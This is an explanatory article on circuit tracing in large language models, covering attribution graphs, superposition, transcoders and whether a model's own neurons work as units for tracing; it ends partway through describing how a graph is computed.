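# Tracing how concepts connect inside a large language model: attribution graphs and proxy measures

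## What it means to trace a connection between concepts in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. Its developers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but training sets the numerical weights, and nobody writes down what they do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out by examining the model's internal computation as well as its answers. In circuit tracing, which is part of that field, they try to find which concepts are active inside a model while it processes a prompt and how those concepts influence one another. The main tool for this at present is the attribution graph, a diagram for one prompt in which the nodes are active concepts and the arrows are the effects of one concept on another.

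The usual example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, was given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and continued with "Austin". A person would probably reason in two steps: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. The model wrote no such steps. It may have gone through Texas internally, which researchers call multi-hop reasoning. Or it may have memorized the completion from similar sentences in training, so that "Dallas" and "capital" together yield "Austin" without Texas as an intermediate step. Both routes produce the same output, and they can coexist, as the paper concludes they do here. To tell them apart, one has to find something inside the model that represents Texas and show that it helped produce the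 answer.

### How a transformer gets from text to a prediction

Claude, like most current language models, is a transformer. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words, word fragments or special characters, and the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. From then on it keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at every token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and every layer reads from it and adds its result back. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

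A model has many layers (GPT-3 has 96), and each layer has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between token positions using several heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head computes a set of weights, called its attention pattern, over that position and all earlier ones. The head uses these weights to mix information from those positions, then adds a transformed version of the mixture to the residual stream of the receiving position. A method can explain what information a head copies without explaining its attention pattern.

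The other part is the MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron, which works on each position by itself. It multiplies the vector up into a larger space, whose coordinates are the neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each neuron separately, and multiplies the result back down. A common choice of function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. If one ignores normalization, which rescales the vector along the way, layer $\ell$ computes

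$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

with $\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. Everything here is addition onto $h$. The residual stream at any layer is therefore the original token vector plus the sum of whatever the attention and MLP parts have added so far, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, call this view central to mechanistic interpretability. It lets a researcher split what a late component reads into shares from earlier components.

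After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Another function turns the logits into probabilities, which are used to choose the next token.

In the Dallas prompt, the model has to produce "Austin" at the position of the last word, "is", but the information about Dallas enters one word earlier, so attention has to carry something across. MLP layers might add "Texas" at the position of "Dallas", and attention might then move that. Attention might instead move "Dallas" and leave a later MLP layer to supply the state. Or a late layer might go directly from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin". The architecture permits all three, so we need evidence from inside the model to tell which one it uses.

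### Neurons, superposition and features

Many neurons respond to several different things, so looking for a single neuron that represents Texas may not work. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They make tracing harder because the single weight between two of them can stand for many possible connections. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) points out that if each neuron has five meanings, the weight stands for 25 possible connections.

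The best-known explanation is superposition. A space with $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ directions at exact right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly at right angles. A network with more concepts to represent than neurons can therefore give each concept its own direction, spread over many neurons, but the directions overlap somewhat. As a result, when one concept is active, others look slightly active too. This interference does little harm as long as each concept is rare, because few are active together and a nonlinear function can cut off the small false signals.

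Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that this really happens in tiny networks. They made up lists of numbers to play the part of concepts, and trained a network to squeeze each list $x$ into fewer dimensions and recover it:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

With five concepts that were always active and only two dimensions, the network kept the two most important concepts at right angles and dropped the other three. When the concepts were rarely active, it stored extra ones in overlapping directions. A version without the ReLU never did this, however rarely the concepts were active.

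If concepts are directions, then directions are what one should look for. Bricken and colleagues write the activity $x$ of an MLP layer as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where each $d_i$ is a direction and $f_i(x)$ measures how active it is, with most of the $f_i$ at zero on any given input. They found the directions by training a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that has to reconstruct the layer's activity from a few active units. From a layer of 512 neurons they extracted 4,096 such units in the run they studied most closely, and many were far easier to interpret than the neurons. A unit of this kind is a feature: a direction or unit inside the model, active on few inputs, that often matches a concept people can name. (Most attribution graphs take their features from transcoders, which imitate what an MLP layer computes.)

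The word "often" matters in that definition because a person, or another model, labels a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active. "The Texas feature" is therefore shorthand for "a feature that is mostly active on text about Texas". Barez and colleagues call something a feature only if it also has a causal role in the model's behaviour, while other researchers use the word in a purely geometric sense. The looser definition is safer for tracing, because the aim is to find out what causal role a feature has.

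The case against using neurons as the unit of analysis is less solid than it once looked. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and note that methods like the sparse autoencoder can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. Bricken and colleagues argue that neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Their example is a model with a single on/off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model is certain in a quarter of cases and guesses among three options in the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two options and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favors the polysemantic neuron.

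Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, go further and question whether tracing needs learned features at all. On a test of subject-verb agreement, about 200 MLP neurons were enough to account for nearly all of the relevant behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model. This result shows how few neurons the task involves, but each one could still have other functions on other prompts.

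### Four things "connected" can mean

Suppose a researcher finds a Dallas feature and a Texas feature and reports that they are connected. This could mean at least four things, and papers do not always make clear which one they have shown.

A connection could mean that the two features **occur together**, so that over a large body of text they tend to be active in the same places. Dallas and Texas would easily pass this test, but so would Dallas and Houston, because people who write about Texas mention both, even if neither feature influences the other inside the model. As Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a correlation between A and B fits equally well with A causing B and with some third thing causing both. The test can also miss a real influence. A feature that strongly suppresses another will seldom be active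 alongside it, so a count of joint appearances will make the pair look unrelated.

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that features can fire together without significantly affecting a model's predictions. The researchers built a graph linking features that fire together, then switched off one connected group at a time and measured how far the model's predictions moved. For most of the concepts and relations they tried, only a few groups had a significant effect. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) uses separate graphs for the two kinds of connection, one showing which concepts appear together across a corpus and the other showing which concepts support which on a given input.

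A connection between two concepts could also mean that **the weights join them**. A feature writes to the residual stream in one direction, and a later feature reads from it in another. The virtual weight is a fixed number that measures how well the two directions line up. The idea comes from the 2021 framework, which multiplies the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one to get their direct connection, however many layers lie between. A large positive virtual weight from Dallas to Texas means that the Dallas feature, whenever it is active, pushes the Texas feature up. One can compute this weight without running the model on any text, so it doesn't show whether the two features are ever active on the same prompt. When thousands of directions share too few dimensions, as in superposition, some will also line up by accident, and the resulting weights can be large without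 playing a useful part in the model's behaviour. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard this as a central obstacle to describing a whole model at once, and say that avoiding it was their main reason for studying single prompts.

The third meaning is that **A contributed to B on this prompt**, and this is what an arrow in an attribution graph stands for. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define the strength of the arrow from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ as

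$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

the activity of the source on this prompt times the virtual weight. If the Dallas feature is silent, it contributes nothing, whatever its weights are. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input, so each one is a share of a sum.

But we can't infer from an input's share of a sum what would have happened without that input. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "say Austin" feature needs an input above 1 to become active, and receives 3 from Texas and 2 directly from Dallas. Without Texas, the larger contributor, the feature would still be active, only more weakly, and the model may well still answer "Austin". Ameisen and colleagues also compute the arrows in a substitute for the model, not the model itself. They adjust the substitute to give exactly the same outputs on that prompt, but warn that it may produce them through different mechanisms.

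Last, it could mean that **changing A changes B**. To test this, a researcher turns down the Texas feature while the original model is running, or replaces it with a California feature, and records what happens downstream. If the answer becomes "Sacramento", whatever the researcher edited does affect the answer. This is the only one of the four that tests influence in the model itself, but the effect may have travelled by a route other than the arrow in question, and it may not carry over to other prompts. If nothing changes, the Texas feature may still have contributed, because the direct path from Dallas may be enough to produce the same answer without it.

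Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If a pattern of internal activity predicts refusals, that shows only that refusal can be read from the model at that layer. If editing the pattern produces refusals, then edits there change refusal under the conditions tested, but the pattern may not be *the* refusal mechanism and may not hold up against new attacks. They place such claims on computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which has three rungs: association, intervention, and the counterfactual question of whether a change would have altered the outcome in a particular case. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. Observing that two concepts occur together belongs on the first rung, and changing one to see its effect on the other belongs on the second. Virtual weights and contributions, which are calculated from the model's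 parameters and activity, fit the ladder less well. In practice, they are useful for predicting which interventions will work.

So the claim that the model used Texas as an intermediate step requires several of these together. Dallas has to raise Texas on this prompt, Texas has to raise "Austin", and changing Texas in the real model has to change the answer.

### Where the approach came from

In 2020 Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, then at OpenAI, found the first circuits of this kind in the image classifier InceptionV1. They defined a circuit as a set of features and the weighted connections between them. They could see from the weights that one neuron detects a car when windows appear above wheels. In the next layer, the model spreads its car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs, which they called superposition.

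*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) extended the programme to transformers, but only to toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, which the researchers had had much less success in understanding. Sparse autoencoders then provided units for analysing MLPs. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues built circuits from interpretable features instead of whole attention heads or neurons, selecting features for their causal effect on the model's behaviour. They also got a classifier to generalize better by removing features that a person judged irrelevant to its task.

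Anthropic followed with two papers on attribution graphs in March 2025. Ameisen and colleagues explained the method using an 18-layer model, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, treating each graph as a source of hypotheses to test by intervening on the model. Some papers have since used the same name for graphs that link prompt tokens to generated text, which do not show the concepts or computations inside the model. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) is one example.

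## Choosing the units to trace: learned features or the model's own neurons

To trace how a model connects Dallas to Texas, a researcher first has to choose the units that will represent each concept in the graph. Until recently, most researchers who traced circuits in language models used features learned by a second network, because single neurons seemed too muddled to label. In 2026, several groups went back to neurons and got good results. The choice affects how large the graph becomes and how much of it a person can read, and it determines whether the nodes are parts of the model or parts of something that imitates it.

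### From autoencoders to transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes the activity at one place in a model. Suppose we have one autoencoder for what enters an MLP layer and another for what comes out, and want to know how strongly a Dallas feature on the way in drives a Texas feature on the way out. The MLP itself lies between them. If the Dallas feature has direction $d$, a small push along $d$ changes the layer's output by

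$$W_2\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma'(W_1 h + b_1)\big)\,W_1 d,$$

where $h$ is the layer's whole input, $W_1$, $W_2$ and $b_1$ are its weights and biases as before, and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the nonlinear function at each neuron. (The "diag" just multiplies each neuron by its own slope.) With ReLU, the slope is 1 for a neuron that is on and 0 for one that is off. Which neurons are on depends on all of $h$, and so on every other feature that happens to be active.

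Suppose a neuron activates only when its total input exceeds 1, and it receives 0.8 from the Dallas feature and 0.8 from the "capital" feature. Slightly increasing the Dallas feature then raises the neuron's output only if the "capital" feature is also present. So no fixed weight connects two autoencoder features through such a neuron, and a researcher has to work out the connection again for every input.

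A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the layer. It takes the MLP's input, activates a few features, and uses only those to estimate the MLP's output. The nonlinear step now happens inside each feature, which has its own threshold. One transcoder feature can directly affect another in a later layer only through the residual stream, which is additive, and attention, which is linear if one holds its patterns and the normalization fixed. The input to each feature, before its threshold, is then a sum of contributions. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda built circuits this way in 2024, and Ameisen and colleagues kept the core of their procedure.

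The threshold still matters. In the example, a transcoder feature might take over the neuron's role, with an arrow of 0.8 from Dallas and another from "capital". The arrows show how much each input contributed, but not that the feature needed both to activate.

### How a cross-layer transcoder works

In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), every layer $\ell$ has its own set of $N$ features. The vector $a^\ell$ holds their activities:

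$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right).$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the original model's residual stream at layer $\ell$, and each row of the encoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}$ is the direction that one feature reads. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise, so it also removes weak positive activity that an ordinary ReLU would keep.

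The features then write to their own layer and to every later one:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

The left-hand side is the CLT's estimate of $y^\ell$, the output of the original MLP at layer $\ell$. The decoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the directions in which features at layer $\ell'$ write to layer $\ell$. To estimate the MLP output at layer 10, for example, the CLT adds up contributions from its features at layers 1 to 10. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) has only the term with $\ell' = \ell$.

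Training minimizes the sum of two quantities over all $L$ layers:

$$L_{\mathrm{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\right\|^2, \qquad L_{\mathrm{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c\,\big\|W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell}\big\|\, a_i^{\ell}\right).$$

The first term is the squared distance between the estimate and the real output. The second is a penalty for having many features active at once, weighted by $\lambda$. Here $a_i^\ell$ is the activity of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$, and $W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is all of that feature's output directions joined into one vector. The penalty includes this vector's length because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every activity and lengthening the output directions to match. The tanh function rises from 0 and flattens out near 1, so a feature that is clearly on adds about the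 same penalty however strong it is, and the total approximately counts the active features. The constant $c$ sets how soon the curve flattens.

Models often strengthen the same concept over several layers in a row. Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) need a separate copy of the feature at each of those layers, while a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can replace the copies with one feature that writes to later layers. For a prompt that asked for an analogy between capitals, Ameisen and colleagues found that the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs, both with 10 million features. A shorter path has fewer places where a missing feature can break the trace, but a CLT can leave out steps that the model itself takes.

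Anthropic trained CLTs of various sizes on its 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest one for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku, the bigger model, had 30 million features, of which 235 were active on an average token, but its error was higher, at 21.7%.

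These errors accumulate when transcoders replace every MLP at once. Each layer then works from input that earlier layers have already distorted, and the CLT was not trained on such input. On the 18-layer model, the largest CLT gave the same top token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was hard because it used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a substitute that differs this often is a poor guide to the model by itself, so attribution graphs add the errors back for each prompt.

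### The 2025 comparison of transcoder designs

In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a joint review of circuit tracing. One part compared transcoder designs on two small open models, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The main measure was the replacement score, roughly the share of the influence on the output that a graph can trace back to the prompt through features rather than error nodes.

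CLTs did better than PLTs, though not dramatically, even with the same number of parameters. The activation function mattered less. JumpReLU worked best in CLTs, but it takes a lot of tuning because the sparsity penalty, the constant inside the tanh and the learning rate interact. TopK, which keeps the $k$ most active features and zeroes the rest, performed almost as well and lets the researcher choose the sparsity directly, but it tends to produce many dead features, which never become active.

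Skip transcoders were a more surprising case. They add a plain linear map from the layer's input to its output,

$$\hat{y} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a + W_{\mathrm{skip}}\,x,$$

and the sparsity penalty doesn't apply to the extra term. In principle this might give a PLT some of the benefits of a CLT at lower cost, since a feature's output would travel on through the linear maps of later layers. The skip versions did reconstruct the MLP outputs better. On GPT-2, however, their replacement scores were generally no higher and often lower, though Llama showed some benefit. The researchers suspect that the linear map also passes on errors from earlier layers.

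They saw a similar result when they fine-tuned a transcoder on GPT-2 to match the original model's predictions. The KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, and the reconstruction error hardly changed. But the replacement score got worse, falling from 0.723 to 0.705. A transcoder can evidently become better at imitating a model but slightly worse as the basis for a graph of it, so reconstruction error alone isn't enough to choose between transcoders.

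The main drawback of CLTs is memory. With $L$ layers, a PLT needs $L$ decoder matrices and a CLT needs $L(L+1)/2$. For Anthropic's 18-layer model, whose first layer has no MLP, that means 153 matrices instead of 17. A CLT's layers must also be trained together, while a PLT's can be trained one at a time. According to Ameisen and colleagues, CLTs still perform better when both get the same amount of computation, but using one requires graphics cards with enough memory to hold it. The review tested a smaller "incremental" CLT, in which features share the weights that write to a given layer. It did about as well as a PLT with the same number of parameters, and matched a full CLT only with a skip connection added.

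Researchers must also decide how to divide a limited number of active features among the layers. Ordinary TopK gives each layer the same allowance on every token. One alternative makes the features of all layers compete for a single allowance. Another, BatchTopK, fixes only the average over a batch of tokens, so that a difficult token can use more. In early results, both performed about as well as ordinary TopK. When the researchers let a CLT distribute its features freely, the number per layer generally rose through the model and then dropped sharply in the last few layers. An equal allowance therefore probably gives some layers too few features and others more than they need, which could look in a graph like a difference in how much the layers do.

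The review also raised the concern that learned features in general can break up the geometry of what a model represents. Other researchers have evidence that transformers place numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition instead show separate "lookup table" features for particular combinations of inputs. These features may give the right output on every prompt and still hide the overall pattern.

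### The case for neurons

Much of this effort would be unnecessary if neurons were usable as units. They are already part of the model, so they need no separate training, and together they reproduce the MLP's output exactly, with no error term to add back. The usual objections are that too many neurons are active at once and that each one represents too many concepts.

Arora and colleagues addressed the first objection, with the subject-verb agreement test already mentioned. Given "The secretaries near the cars", a model should prefer "have" to "has". Let $m$ be the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one. To test a set of neurons $C$, they left those neurons alone and fixed every other one at its average over the dataset. Then they calculated

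$$\mathrm{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the full model, $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron at its average, and each $m$ is a mean over the test sentences. A value of 1 means that the chosen neurons restore the whole preference. They also did the reverse, fixing only the chosen neurons at their averages. If the model still preferred the right verb after that, the set must have missed something.

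About 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B came close to a perfect score on both tests, matching features from sparse autoencoders. Neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because researchers had used the coordinates of the MLP's *output*, which have no special status. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so training is more likely to line concepts up with neurons than with those coordinates. Switching from outputs to neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller. RelP, a better method for choosing which neurons to keep, closed the rest of the gap. It estimates each neuron's effect on the answer from a linear approximation of the model.

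However, the task is easier than it sounds because the sentences in each test share a template. The averages probably already indicate that a verb comes next, so the 200 neurons need to add little beyond whether it is singular or plural. Arora and colleagues also compared neurons with autoencoders here, not with CLTs.

#### Neurons inside transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found something odder, which is that many transcoder features are copies of neurons. Most current models use gated MLPs, in which neuron $i$ computes

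$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i,$$

where $g_i$ and $u_i$ are two separate readings of the input. Since $u_i$ can be negative, the neuron can push its output direction either way, and Shabalin and Piotrowski count it as two units, one for each sign. They call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if the direction it reads and the direction it writes both nearly match those of one neuron. As a cutoff they use a cosine similarity of 0.6 or 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Two random directions in a space this large would almost always be close to 0.

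They looked at 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In the late layers of the Gemma models, neuron features made up from 5.9% of the dictionary in the 1B model to 37.1% in the 27B model, but accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activity because they fire far more often than other features. Early layers had few of them. For all but one of the transcoders tested, neuron features made up at least 40% of the attribution graph nodes in the last third of the layers.

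Shabalin and Piotrowski then asked which features follow the MLP's own computation, and for this they compared Jacobians. The Jacobian of a layer at a given token is the matrix of its slopes. It records how much each output number changes when one nudges each input number. The MLP's Jacobian is the expression from the start of this section without the $d$, adjusted for gating. A transcoder's is a sum with one term per feature,

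$$J_T = \sum_i a_i'\, d_i\, e_i^{\top},$$

where $e_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ reads, $d_i$ is the direction it writes, and $a_i'$ is the slope of its activation. Because it is a sum, one can drop a group of features and see what is left. To compare two Jacobians, they treated each matrix as one long list of numbers and took the cosine between the lists.

At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP's. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. In the late layers, keeping only the most active neurons, without any training, did as well as the full transcoder or better.

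This should concern anyone who traces circuits with transcoders, because an arrow in a graph is supposed to reflect what happens when something changes. A transcoder may give nearly the right output for an input and still respond wrongly to small changes in it, and 0.3 is far below 1. The comparison covers only very small changes, so the results for larger edits, such as swapping Texas for California, could be better or worse.

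Retraining gave similar results. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and counted the features that appeared in both. With a million features each, about 22,000 recurred, and roughly half of those were neuron features. The layer has 20,480 neurons, counting each sign separately. With 32,000 features each, 9,800 recurred, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. In one training setup, many of the remaining features had stayed close to their random starting directions, so what such a feature responds to may depend as much on chance as on the model. With JumpReLU, most of the features that were ever active moved away from their starting directions.

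Other researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer before Shabalin and Piotrowski found features matching these neurons in three transcoders. Removing these features' contributions cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. No other features had a strong effect.

Transcoders find concepts that single neurons lack. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested a large sample of two-word phrases. For 75.6% of them, a transcoder feature activated most strongly on the phrase itself, while the figure for neurons in ordinary models was close to zero. When Gemma 3 4B had to translate the Russian word for "red", three neurons were active at one layer, each with several meanings. The transcoder had features that combined two to four neurons and responded only to red. It is still unclear whether the model itself uses such combinations as units.

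#### Do neurons mean one thing?

The second objection, that each neuron has too many meanings, is harder to settle because people disagree about what counts as one meaning. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, try to avoid this disagreement by looking at what a neuron does. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest.

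They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using only the description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This was an easy test because a passage about Colorado stands out from random text. In a harder test, a model used the description to guess the neuron's activity token by token. Replacing a switched-off neuron's activity with these guesses repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired, at least where the neuron was strongly active. Most impressively, the agents could use a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which would be unlikely if the description were vague or wrong.

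A companion essay, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), goes further and argues that the field misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata helped find the image-model circuit in which a car feature spreads over dog neurons. He now says that nothing later in the network reads that combination back out, so the network wasn't storing the car there. He thinks neurons gain new meanings by extending one they already have. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job when each sign is counted separately, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

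These percentages depend heavily on what one is willing to group together, as Cammarata acknowledges. One could fairly call a neuron that responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself" polysemantic, even with a good explanation of how it came to respond to both. For tracing, that explanation is less important than whether a reader can tell which of the two meanings the neuron is responding to on a given prompt.

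In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in Anthropic's Fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) answer three objections to neurons by looking at what neurons output. The first is that many neurons respond to unrelated inputs. In the cases they sampled, though, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts *at once* only about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, adds "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. The second objection is that meanings shift from layer to layer, but when they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the meaning stayed roughly the same across most of them. The third is that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. They found that those neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact.

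The "John" neuron also shows how automatic node labels can mislead. An existing description, based on when the neuron is active, does not mention John, so someone who relied on it would see an arrow into "John" from a node that seemed to be about something else.

### Why the measurements disagree

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with the model's own neurons. Both cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and per-layer transcoders (PLTs) did much better than the neurons on reconstruction error, sparsity and automated ratings of interpretability.

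Their test put neurons at a disadvantage, though, because it set every neuron below an activity threshold to zero without compensating for the loss. Each weak neuron contributes little, but thousands of them together contribute a lot. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same poor result when they tried this on Gemma 3 4B. Using only the most active neurons to estimate the MLP's output was worse than always predicting the average. They then added a linear map after the remaining neurons and trained it to correct the output. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions fell below that of the transcoders, although the reconstruction error stayed much higher.

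The better unit depends on whether one wants to reproduce the MLP's output or the model's predictions. I would normally care more about the predictions, but the comparison was a bit uneven.

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained their map partly on KL divergence, which gives it an advantage over any transcoder trained only for reconstruction. The 2025 review had already shown that fine-tuning a transcoder on KL divergence improves its score too.

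Arora and colleagues measured something different. They chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, so they could include a weakly active neuron and leave out a strongly active but irrelevant one. They fixed the other neurons at their average values, which disrupts the model less than setting them to zero. They also had to explain only a preference between two verbs, whereas a replacement model has to predict arbitrary text. Arora and colleagues point out that Ameisen and colleagues reported results only for neurons thresholded by activity, and not for the simpler comparison in which all the neurons replace the CLT features.

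Interpretability ratings depend on whether they cover only a unit's strongest activations or the full range. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons score about as well as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but lower over the full range. The descriptions from Tigges and colleagues also work best for strong activations. They defend this focus by showing that weak activations matter little. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%.

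*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models, with less clear-cut results. Larger models needed a smaller share but a larger number of their neurons to stay within the same 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. According to the post, Goodfire's test also left one always-active expert untouched. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% with a more efficient way of choosing them.

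In Claude 3.5 Haiku, 235 CLT features are active per token, far fewer than those 286,000 neurons. The standards are very different, since a 2.9% rise in loss is a much stricter limit than any the CLTs met. Still, nobody could read a graph with hundreds of thousands of nodes per token. A small set of neurons can explain one behaviour, but there is no sign yet that a small set can explain everything a large model does on a token.

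Switching to neurons would not remove interference between weights either, even if the neurons were good units to trace. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that models compress features into overlapping directions in the residual stream, where space is scarcer, but not in the neurons, where the additional overlap would create too much noise. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, regard neurons as polysemantic, but they also see a problem in the residual stream that would produce interference even between perfect features.

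### Training a model to be traceable

Another option is to change the model. In 2025 Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most of the weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. For simple hand-made tasks, they could cut such a model down to a small circuit whose neurons often matched recognizable concepts. This method needs no substitute network, so there is no mismatch between a substitute and the model. However, these models perform worse than ordinary ones of the same size, and the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The method is useful for learning what circuits look like, but a circuit in a specially trained model is only indirect evidence about how Claude or Llama connects Dallas to Austin.

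### Which unit for which purpose

For a readable graph of a single prompt, a CLT is still a good first choice if someone has already trained one for the model. Those who train their own should aim for about 5 to 10 times as many active features as they want in the final graph, according to the 2025 review, and prune the rest afterwards. PLTs or neurons are safer for finding the layer where a step happens, because a CLT can merge steps from different layers.

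Transcoders also suit early layers and very specific concepts, such as a particular two-word phrase. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against using transcoders with fewer than four times as many features as the layer has neurons. In practice, this minimum rules them out for mixture-of-experts models, which already have a great many neurons.

Neurons are the obvious choice for a model that has no transcoder, or for following one behaviour through many training checkpoints, where each checkpoint might otherwise need its own transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest keeping about 64 neurons per layer and treating each neuron's positive and negative signs as separate units. Neurons can also be enough for detecting or steering a behaviour without tracing it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons steered models about as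 well as trained methods. The neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

Using both learned features and neurons is often worthwhile. If an important transcoder feature reads and writes in nearly the same directions as a single neuron, a researcher can edit that neuron in the original model and see whether the answer changes. If a feature matches no neuron and doesn't reappear when the researcher retrains the transcoder, researchers need much stronger evidence before treating it as a step in the model's reasoning.

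## Computing an attribution graph for one prompt

To make an attribution graph, a researcher runs the model on a prompt, expresses that run in terms of features, and calculates how much each feature added to the input of every later one. The procedure comes from Ameisen and colleagues. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes it step by step for per-layer transcoders.

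### Building the local replacement model

The researcher first runs the original model on the prompt and records the MLP's inputs and outputs at every layer and token position, along with the attention patterns and the normalization denominators. The transcoders then process the recorded MLP inputs to determine which features are active and how strongly.

Next, the transcoders take the place of the MLPs. Their output $\hat{y}$ is not quite the same as the MLP's output $y$, so the researcher adds back the difference,

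$$e_c^{\ell} = y_c^{\ell} - \hat{y}_c^{\ell},$$

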